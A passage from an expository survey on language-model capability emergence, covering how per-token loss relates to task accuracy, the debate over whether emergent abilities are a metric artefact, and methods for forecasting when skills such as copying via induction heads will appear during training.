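A skill may not depend on a small set of training texts. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, influential texts appeared evenly throughout training, with no cluster just before the copying heads emerged. Influential texts from earlier or later in training also worked as substitutes. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training texts while the heads were forming. Models that had lost the most influential texts developed the heads more slowly but eventually caught up.

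This makes a failure to find a common cause weak evidence that the tokens don't share a skill. If a skill draws a little from each of a million documents, each document's score may be too small to distinguish from noise, even though together the documents explain the whole drop. In the 152-million-parameter arithmetic model, removing a random 1% of the blocks in a window typically changed the loss on the test problems by about 0.1% to 1%.

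Training long before the drop can also contribute to it. In *MathaMAGICal*, an 86-million-parameter model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 problems after 800 steps of arithmetic, while one trained first on web text solved 26. Attribution limited to those 800 steps would miss the effect of the code. Baherwani and colleagues found that copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one could make the earlier model succeed at a task. In those cases, much of what the task required was already in place, so the data from the last few hundred steps would explain only the final part of the learning.

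Storage and compute limit all of these methods. Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences per step, or about 146 million over a run. Storing a compressed gradient for each sequence, at TrackStar's size and two bytes per number, would take about 19 terabytes for a single checkpoint. A 100-step window needs only 13 gigabytes, but the repeated retraining takes a lot of compute. *MathaMAGICal* repeated each of its four main windows 48 times. At the scale of current frontier models, developers could do this for a few important drops at most.

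The best test for those few groups would start from a checkpoint shortly before the drop. Researchers would use attribution on half the tokens in a group to identify a kind of training text. They would then continue training without that text and, as a control, without the same amount of random text, using several seeds for each. If the tokens share a skill, removing the identified text should also delay the drop for the other half of the group, but not for unrelated tokens. None of these experiments ran this test on a group that an algorithm had found in ordinary text.

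## From token loss to success at a task

Even when a drop in loss is real, shared by many tokens and traceable to texts about a skill, the model may still fail every test of that skill. A model can also go from failing a test to passing it while its token losses barely change. Both are possible because test scores are rarely proportional to token losses.

### A ten-token answer

Suppose that the answer to a question is ten tokens long and every token must be right. Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gives to the correct token at position $t$ when all the earlier tokens are correct. The chance that it samples the whole answer is

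$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{10} = e^{-(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_{10})}$$

The table shows what happens if all ten tokens have the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

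Between the first row and the second, the loss falls by 0.47 nats per token, but the success rate rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the second row and the last, the loss falls by only 0.21 nats, but the success rate rises by 80 points. Someone who looked only at the success rate would miss most of the improvement in loss and be surprised by the later jump in success.

A large drop in one token's loss can also leave the score almost unchanged. Suppose eight of the ten tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the ninth goes from 0.01 to 0.9, and the tenth stays at 0.02. The loss on the ninth token falls by 4.5 nats, but the chance of a fully correct answer only rises from 0.02% to 1.7%, because the tenth token is still unlikely.

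These percentages apply to a model that samples its answer. If the model always outputs its most probable token, its result on a single question flips abruptly from wrong to right, but the table still roughly applies across many questions. If the most probable token is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 11% of the model's answers are entirely right.

Even the mean loss on the correct answers doesn't determine a model's score, because the score also depends on how the loss is spread across questions. Suppose two models each have a mean loss of 5 nats per answer on a test with two questions. If the first has a loss of 5 on both, it succeeds 0.7% of the time. If the second has losses of 0.1 and 9.9, it gets one question right about 90% of the time and the other almost never, for a score of about 45%.

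### Emergence as a product of the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of calculation to challenge many reports of sudden abilities. Assume that the loss per token falls as a power of model size $N$, with constants $c$ and $\alpha$. Accuracy on an answer of $n$ tokens is then approximately

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-n\,(c/N)^{\alpha}}$$

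The loss falls smoothly, but accuracy stays near zero for a while and then climbs. This apparent jump disappears if the metric is token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's output into the correct answer. Token edit distance is roughly $n(1-p)$, like the last column of the table, and falls steadily.

To test this, they had four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at the largest sizes, but token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models' accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

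They then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed cases used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives partial credit. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The researchers also deliberately made small image models appear to gain an ability suddenly, although their reconstruction error fell smoothly, by using a score that counted only images with an error below a cut-off.

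Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, not that language models can't have them. Their formula also limits how much the metric can explain. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token must fall by a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. If the loss fell with an exponent of 0.34, the Chinchilla value for model size, that would take a model about 9,000 times larger. For a tenfold increase in size to produce the same rise, the exponent would have to be about 1.3. A very sharp jump between neighbouring model sizes would therefore mean that the loss on the answer tokens is falling much faster than the mean loss, which measurements of token loss could detect.

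### Abilities that still jump

Jason Wei, who compiled the list of claimed emergent abilities that the critics analysed, accepts that the probability of the right answer often improves smoothly. But in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink as models grow. On some other tasks, partial-credit scores jump at the same model size as accuracy. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table also stay discontinuous under other metrics.

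The survey also criticizes the formula behind part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which divides the range of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below the critics' threshold for emergence, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

A partial-credit metric can also be a poor guide to task success. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined one such metric, token edit distance, on a task in which models unscramble words. It improved at first and then levelled off, and it barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. It was so weakly related to exact-match accuracy that even a perfect forecast of it would be little help in predicting how many words a model could unscramble.

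The highest loss on any token in the answer is a better continuous substitute for exact match, since the least probable token sets an upper limit on the chance of success. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used this measure on small models adding numbers of unfamiliar lengths. Models that differed only in their seed still fell into separate clusters, so the split between success and failure was not just a result of the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those jumps suggest a real change in the models but are not evidence of success at any particular task.

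Thresholds also matter to the people who use a model. In Wei's example, a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer. A program with one wrong token may not run. A developer who knows that the loss is falling smoothly still needs to know how far it must fall before the model writes working programs. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the mirage argument doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve suddenly, or when.

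It would therefore be a mistake to treat the dispute as one about whether jumps exist.

 The practical question is whether measurements on weaker models can show where the threshold is, and how soon a stronger model will cross it.

### Measuring success rates near zero

A test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 0.1%. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such small rates with PassUntil, a method that samples a very large number of answers. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, measuring its success rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 successes, or a million samples.

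If a question has only one correct answer, sampling is unnecessary, because a total loss of 9.2 nats on that answer means a success rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling is useful when many different outputs are correct, as with programs that only have to pass a set of tests.

With PassUntil, small models showed consistent improvement on tasks where ordinary tests had recorded almost none, and success rates followed a scaling law. But the researchers also found "accelerated emergence", in which the success rate improves faster and faster as models grow and the standard formula no longer fits. So even with more precise measurement, a forecast based on the early part of the curve may be too low.

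### Why multiple choice is harder to predict

Multiple-choice tests usually count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options share the other 0.6. The model is right if each wrong option has 0.2, but wrong if one of them has nearly all of the 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

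The loss on the correct option can fall while the model goes from right to wrong. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.05, its loss falls by 1.6 nats. But if the probability of a wrong option rises from 0.008 to 0.06 over the same period, the model switches to the wrong option. Both probabilities could rise because the model has learned what kind of answer the question calls for.

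Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability this costs. They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the model's score followed the amount of training computation, at three stages:

1. Start with the log-probability of the correct option, which is the negative of its loss. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with computation above 0.75.
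2. Divide the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options. Only about 40% of questions still had a correlation that high.
3. Record whether the correct option came first. The correlations fell further.

The Brier score was hardly more predictable than the relative probabilities in the second step, because it also depends on the wrong options. The fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions either. Knowing the average probability of wrong options isn't enough to predict the score, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes it only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option.

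The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as computation increased, which suggests that researchers might be able to forecast each option's probability separately. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. It is unclear whether such forecasts could be accurate enough to predict when a model will start getting a particular question right.

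### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Mean loss may predict some abilities even though it gives no information about individual answers. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Three of the models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. When they plotted test scores against training loss, the three models' curves overlapped, so a small model with a long training run scored about the same as a large model with a shorter run if their losses were equal.

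On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually climbed. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

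They also checked whether the threshold was an artefact of the metric. On the two exam datasets, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score both began to show real improvement at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been falling before that point, but it can fall just because a model becomes less overconfident. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 0.7 on one option and 0.1 on each of the others, and is right a quarter of the time, has a Brier score of 1.02. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a score of 0.75. The smooth Brier scores for LaMDA would be stronger evidence of gradual learning if they were below the level for random guessing.

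The evidence for the threshold comes mostly from the three long runs, because the 28 smaller models, with at most 500 billion training tokens each, stayed close to chance on the four harder datasets. This evidence doesn't imply that reaching a loss of 2.2 causes the ability. If models of different sizes learn skills in roughly the same order, any given skill will appear at about the same mean loss in each model. A developer can use the mean loss to predict when a skill will appear only after seeing at least one model pass the threshold.

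Like any mean loss, the reading of 2.2 also depends on the data and tokenizer. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, show how large this effect is. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one set of texts relates to its loss on another. For test questions, they measured only the loss on the correct answer. The relationship followed a shifted power law:

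$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants and the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses the model could reach. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, and changing the tokenizer shifted it moderately. The type of network made little difference, and model size and optimizer settings made almost none. A threshold measured on one model is therefore more likely to carry over to a larger model with the same data than to a model of the same size with different data.

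The law held even on tests where the models never did better than chance. This regular signal before any success is encouraging for early warning. But, as in the example of Australia's capital, the loss also falls when a model learns only what kind of answer to expect. That lowers the loss on plausible wrong answers too, so a smooth loss curve while accuracy is at chance may contain little information about the ability to choose correctly.

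### How well can anyone forecast test scores?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related test performance to loss on general text. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to use or rose suddenly.

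The conclusion can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues used a reading test called CoQA to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on the test when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code.

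The figure of 39% partly reflects the design of the original experiments. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, showed no trend in another set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared over a wider range. Other tasks might also look more regular with more models or more test questions. Still, a developer usually has only a limited range of small models, so a missing trend is an obstacle even if one would appear later.

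Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, accuracy $Q$ followed

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

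where $C$ is the amount of training computation and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counted as zero. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the mirage argument, with computation in place of model size.

They also compared this direct formula with the usual two-stage method, which first predicts the loss on the correct answers and then converts it to accuracy. They fitted both methods to models below a certain amount of computation, then predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the two versions of the two-stage method by 4.4 and 4.7. The loss tracked accuracy closely in the smaller models, but a small error in the predicted loss became a larger one in the predicted accuracy.

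For tasks that models can already do fairly well, adding token loss to the forecast may make it worse. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, so it can predict how quickly an existing ability will improve but not when a new one will appear. Leaving out the weaker models also helps explain why their results look so much better than those of Lourie and colleagues, because scores are hardest to predict when they are close to chance. The forecast also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on maths and code throughout.

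### Choosing which tokens to count

Most tokens in a solution are easy or unimportant, so the mean loss on a solution may be a poor measure of a model's skill at the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for better ways to combine a model's predictions across tokens. They give the model an expert solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and record its predictions at each token without having it generate any text. They use the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

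They tried ten measures of each prediction, including the token loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether that token was in the top few, and how uncertain the model was. They combined each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 proxy metrics.

| Weighting | Tokens that count most |
|---|---|
| Uniform | all tokens equally |
| Probability | tokens the model predicts well |
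| Disagreement with the expert | tokens the model predicts badly |
| Entropy | places where the model is unsure what comes next |
| Inverse entropy | places where the model is confident, rightly or wrongly |
| Frequency | common tokens |
| Inverse frequency | rare tokens |
| Gaussian | tokens with a loss close to the average |

The first experiment ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks. Patel and colleagues used four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models to choose or fit the proxy, then tested it on the other two benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the true ranking. The best single proxy reached 0.54, a combination of three reached 0.78, and a weighted combination of all 80 proxies reached 0.81.

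No single weighting was best for everything. The single proxy chosen most often was whether the model's first choice matched the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens. For combinations of three, the researchers most often selected the model's uncertainty, weighted towards places where it was most uncertain, and top-five accuracy, weighted towards common tokens.

Token loss on the expert solutions wasn't enough by itself. An earlier method called rBridge, which gives more weight to tokens that the expert model assigns high probability, had a correlation of only 0.33. But the combined proxies had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them using many of the same models' scores on similar benchmarks. Ranking the models by their average score on those benchmarks would be a useful comparison, because a model that is good at one reasoning test is often good at others.

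Proxies also helped choose training data. Researchers had trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 collections of text, and the task was to predict which of any two collections would give the better model. Top-five accuracy, measured on very small models and weighted towards common tokens, gave the correct prediction for more than 85% of pairs. This took about 0.001% of the computation used for the full-sized models. Ordinary test scores needed about 10,000 times as much computation as this proxy to predict equally well.

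The third experiment comes closest to testing early warning. The researchers followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, and used its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with a proxy, 5.9 with loss on general text and 5.5 with the number of training steps alone. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy, for example, the forecast from the proxy was off by 4.9 points and the forecast from loss by 0.1.

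These results suggest that token predictions contain more information about ability than the mean loss does, if the tokens come from solutions to the right kind of task. But the long-range forecast covers only one training run and fairly easy tests. Patel and colleagues haven't tested the proxies on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, or shown that a proxy can predict a sudden jump.

### When loss on the answer tracks ability

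Loss is most informative when an answer is short and has only one correct wording, such as the result of a sum. For open-ended questions, researchers can measure the total probability of the correct answer, and for multiple-choice questions, they can compare the probability of the correct option with that of the most probable wrong one. In both cases, they should examine questions one at a time before averaging the results.

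The loss on a reference answer is much less useful when many wordings are correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.04 to each of 20 correct explanations. It answers correctly 80% of the time, but its loss on any one explanation is 3.2 nats. If further training shifts it toward the style of the reference answer, the probability of that answer might rise to 0.4 while the total for all 20 stays at 0.8. The loss on the reference answer then falls by 2.3 nats, although the model is no better at the task. For such tasks, sampling answers and having a person or a program check them works better.

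Long chains of actions magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each of 200 actions right 99% of the time completes the whole chain 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the chain 82% of the time, although its loss is only 0.009 nats per action lower. In practice, a model may correct some of its mistakes. If the 99% model recovers from half of them, it succeeds 37% of the time.

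Token loss on an expert's solution doesn't measure whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, because the model always sees the expert's correct actions so far. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study of small changes to a model that processes images and text, one change improved the model's predictions of Arabic handwriting when it had the correct preceding text, but lowered its score by 0.012 when it had to write the whole answer itself. To find out whether a model can recover, researchers have to let it act, or start it from situations that contain typical mistakes.

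The loss on an answer also depends on whether the model reasons first. A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.05 straight after the question (a loss of 3.0 nats) and 0.9 after writing out good reasoning (0.1 nats). Wei notes that writing out reasoning made small models worse than answering directly but made large models much better, so this change might not show up at all in the loss on direct answers.

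Measuring the loss after an expert's reasoning is not a complete solution, because a model may be able to follow an argument that it couldn't have produced. The relevant quantity is the average probability of the right answer over the model's own lines of reasoning:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

where $r$ is a line of reasoning and $P(r)$ is the chance that the model writes it. If a model finds a useful approach once in 1,000 attempts and then nearly always gets the right answer, its success rate is about 0.1%, even though its loss on the answer after an expert's reasoning is close to zero. Researchers can estimate the sum by sampling, but they would have to do so again after any later training that changes how the model reasons.

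## Predicting when a capability will arrive

Suppose a model's loss on the answers to chemistry questions falls by 3 nats between two checkpoints. Anyone who notices the drop has detected a change that already happened. To predict it, they would have needed to say at an earlier checkpoint that the loss would fall, and roughly when. Most work on token losses is detection, and much of it is done after training has ended, when the whole loss curve is available.

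Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out how to score a prediction. The event is the first point in training at which the model passes a fixed test of the capability. A forecasting rule may use only the measurements made so far, and may raise one alarm. Its lead time is

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

so an alarm at step 5,000 for a capability that arrives at step 6,000 has a lead of 1,000 steps. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those in which the capability never arrives. Measuring it requires such runs, and most studies have none.

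A good forecast also gives a range. A 90% interval is calibrated if it contains the true arrival time in about 90% of new runs. The interval must also be narrow enough to be useful, since "some time before the end of training" would nearly always be right. A high correlation between alarm times and arrival times doesn't show that the alarms come early, because a rule that raises its alarm at the moment the capability arrives has a perfect correlation and a lead of zero.

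### Loss on repeated text

The best-documented sudden change in token losses concerns how well a model uses the text it has already read. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 Transformers during training. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more to go on, so the researchers measured

$$S = \bar\ell_{500} - \bar\ell_{50}$$

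which is the mean loss on the 500th token of a text minus the mean loss on the 50th. General improvement lowers both losses and largely cancels out. After 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 500th token was still less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th. By 5 billion tokens the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text.

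Over the same period, the models developed induction heads. An induction head is an attention head, one of a Transformer's many separate attention units, that continues sequences that have occurred before. It needs the help of another head in an earlier layer. Take the name "Dursleys", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "leys":

1. When the name first appears, the earlier head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "leys" now contains the information that "urs" came before it.
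2. When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to positions that came after an "urs", and finds "leys".
3. It raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

As induction heads formed, the loss on a later "leys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* dropped sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and the model now predicted it again.

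Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each token's key, the information that attention uses to find it, included part of the previous token's key. This change does what the earlier head does. With it, one-layer models developed the ability, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models took away much of the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, in some cases from just 15 checkpoints.

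Per-token loss does not predict copying in advance, because the losses change while the induction heads are forming. Copying is also unusually easy to detect. Repeated text is so common that learning to copy it made a visible bump in the aggregate loss, whereas learning arithmetic would not. But the copying mechanism has two parts, and seeing the earlier head form might give some warning of the second.

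### Changes inside the model that come first

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an order of this kind for grammar. They trained BERT, a 12-layer model that learns by filling in missing words, three times with different random seeds. They measured how often attention heads linked a word to its grammatical partner, such as an adjective to its noun. They tested grammar by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one.

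In all three runs, the mean loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention jumped at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The grammar scores jumped only after that. To test whether the attention was necessary, the researchers added a penalty for attending to grammatical partners. The jump in grammar scores disappeared, and after 100,000 steps the model scored 67%, compared with 74% for the model trained without the penalty.

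In the ordinary runs, the mean loss started to drop at about the same time as attention changed, so it would have given about as much warning. Attention is still the better signal, because the loss would have given a false alarm in the penalized runs. There it also dropped suddenly, at about step 6,000, as the model learned some other way to predict words, but the jump in grammar never followed.

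The lead was also short, since both changes happened within the same 10,000 steps. Chen and colleagues date a change by comparing the slopes before and after it. With a comparison span of 5,000 steps, as in their example, confirming the first change would take at least half of the time between the two.

Chen and colleagues found that, across seeds, models with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. Rewarding this attention throughout training left the grammar score at 74% and raised the mean loss from 1.77 to 2.39. The absence of a precursor also does not rule out a capability. Chen and colleagues note that models penalized for grammatical attention eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

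Researchers understand plateaus better in much simpler tasks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) studied networks that learn the parity of $k$ relevant bits among $n$. The networks made no visible progress for roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps and then learned the task abruptly. One possible explanation was that training searches at random until it finds the right bits. In that case no forecast could work, because the expected wait after 10,000 unsuccessful steps would be as long as it was at the start.

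Barak and colleagues showed that the average gradient slightly favours the relevant bits, so training gradually strengthens the network's response to them while the loss and the error rate stay flat. Something inside the network therefore contains information about when the skill will arrive, but the loss on the answer does not.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a way to measure hidden progress in modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with, say, 113 hours. Small Transformers first memorize the training sums and much later become able to do new ones, a delayed jump known as grokking. The researchers worked out the algorithm that the finished network uses. It represents numbers as waves of a few key frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. They then measured two losses at earlier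 checkpoints:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing every frequency except the key ones. It measures how well the general algorithm works alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss after removing the key frequencies. It measures how well the network does without the algorithm.

Both changed steadily before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general algorithm was already in place, but noise from the memorized answers obscured it. The jump came when the network removed the memorized answers.

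Restricted loss is still a loss on the answer token, so token losses can reveal hidden progress if someone first removes the right parts of the network. But Nanda and colleagues knew which parts to remove only because they had the finished network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues find that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. They add that studies have not shown that the numbers from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining, where models see far more data and see most of it only once.

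### Forecasts from frequency

If a skill arrives late because it is rare, counting its examples in the training data could give a forecast before training starts. Suppose a language model learns to add two-digit numbers at step 2,000, and sums with dates are a tenth as common in the data. It would learn the date sums at step 20,000 under the quantization model, in which learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, but at about step 10,000 under the idealised Domino model. The forecast is therefore uncertain by a factor of two even in this simple case.

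Prerequisites can cause larger errors, since how long a skill takes to learn also depends on what the model can already do. If sums with dates require knowing how many days each month has, and the model doesn't learn this until step 50,000, the forecast of 20,000 is much too early. The forecast could also be much too late if ordinary addition provides four fifths of what the model needs, since the remaining fifth might take only 4,000 steps and the skill would arrive at step 6,000.

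A capability can also arrive later when the training data contains many other patterns to learn. Howe designed artificial languages to test when models learn to copy repeated sequences. One early design contained so many other patterns that the models did not learn to copy before training ended. Howe suspects that the patterns compete for the same updates, but has not tested this.

A forecast from data statistics can still work for a single well-studied skill. Howe describes an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that uses the batch size, the context length and the statistics of word pairs to predict when induction heads form. Five Pythia runs with the same batch size and context length all began to copy at about 2.1 billion tokens, which is consistent with the equation. But the equation predicts the same point in training for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain differences between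 seeds. And for most skills in ordinary text, nobody knows how to count the examples.

### The order in which skills arrive

If capabilities emerged in a stable order, knowing that order would help even if nobody could predict dates. For example, if long division always came soon after multiplication, a model that had just learned to multiply could be expected to learn long division soon. Liu and colleagues followed 91 simple tasks through training and compared the order in which the tasks emerged in 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, and was often high even between models with different designs and training data. Copying came first, followed soon after by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and arithmetic with several steps came last.

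A rank correlation of 0.81 means that if one model learns task A before task B, another model learns them in the same order roughly four times out of five. The order is useful but far from fixed. It was also much less stable when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of emergence.

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
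| half of the model's own best score | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues explain that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being good at the task. Part of the difference between results with fixed and relative thresholds may also come from tasks that models never learned. With a fixed threshold, those tasks tie for last place in the order of emergence, so two models that fail at the same tasks count as agreeing about them. With a relative threshold, every task on which a model scores above zero counts as emerging at some point.

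Thirty-eight of the tasks combined two simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. So if a part hasn't emerged, that is only moderate evidence that the combined task hasn't either. Some of the cases where the combined task came first may reflect noise, since checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart and several tests had only 10 or 20 questions.

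Liu and colleagues predicted how accuracy on a combined task changed during training without using any scores from that task. They found the tasks on which the model's internal activity was most similar to its activity on the combined task, then combined the accuracy curves of those tasks. Across models, the average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84. When they used only the simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points.

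The method predicts accuracy on an untested task at step 50,000 from accuracy on other tasks at the same step, so it does not forecast when a capability will arrive. It also measures internal activity only on questions the model answers correctly, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task. The method could reduce the number of tests that developers have to run on each checkpoint. To get advance warning, they would need to combine the similarities from a finished model with the early part of the curves from a new one, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

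### Finetuning weaker models

The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found can be identified only after a model has passed them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) estimate such thresholds from models that have not yet reached them. Finetuning a model on examples of a task lets it succeed at a higher pretraining loss, and with more examples, even weaker models can succeed.

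In outline, they describe performance as

$$\text{Perf} \approx B + A\,\max\big(0,\; E(D) - L\big)$$

where $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is the rate of improvement and $E(D)$ is the loss at which improvement begins after finetuning on $D$ examples. They finetune several small models on different amounts of data, fit a curve to $E(D)$, and extend it to the very small amount of data that fits in a prompt.

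Suppose small models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.5 with 10,000 examples, 2.4 with 1,000 and 2.3 with 100. If the trend continues, a model with ten examples in its prompt should begin to succeed at a loss of 2.2. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.35 could then use an ordinary scaling law to estimate how much more training the model would need to reach 2.2.

Snell and colleagues could predict, using only small models, whether a capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Their method can give a warning before the larger model exists, which is impossible with signals measured during that model's training. But it requires researchers to specify the task and collect examples of it. It also makes predictions for a given model size, so it can't predict the step at which a particular training run will learn the task.

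### Why the same skill arrives at different times

Forecasts from frequency, order and finetuning all give the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so they miss differences caused by the random seed. Baherwani and colleagues found such differences in Pythia models with at most 410 million parameters, which learned the same skill at different steps depending on the seed. They tested four skills with one prompt each: continuing a repeated string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared before, giving the next entry in a numbered list, and indirect object identification.

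Copying the attention patterns of the most important heads, up to 16 of them, from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it made the earlier checkpoint succeed. For the repeated string, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another copied, both kinds that Olsson and colleagues described. This method can't give a warning in the same run, because it needs patterns from a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet.

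Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks whose correct patterns they knew. In one, a small Transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped. They examined one of these drops and found that two attention heads had just learned which three input bits mattered. Networks with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders, which makes sense because each output bit was the parity of three input bits, leaving little except chance to determine the order.

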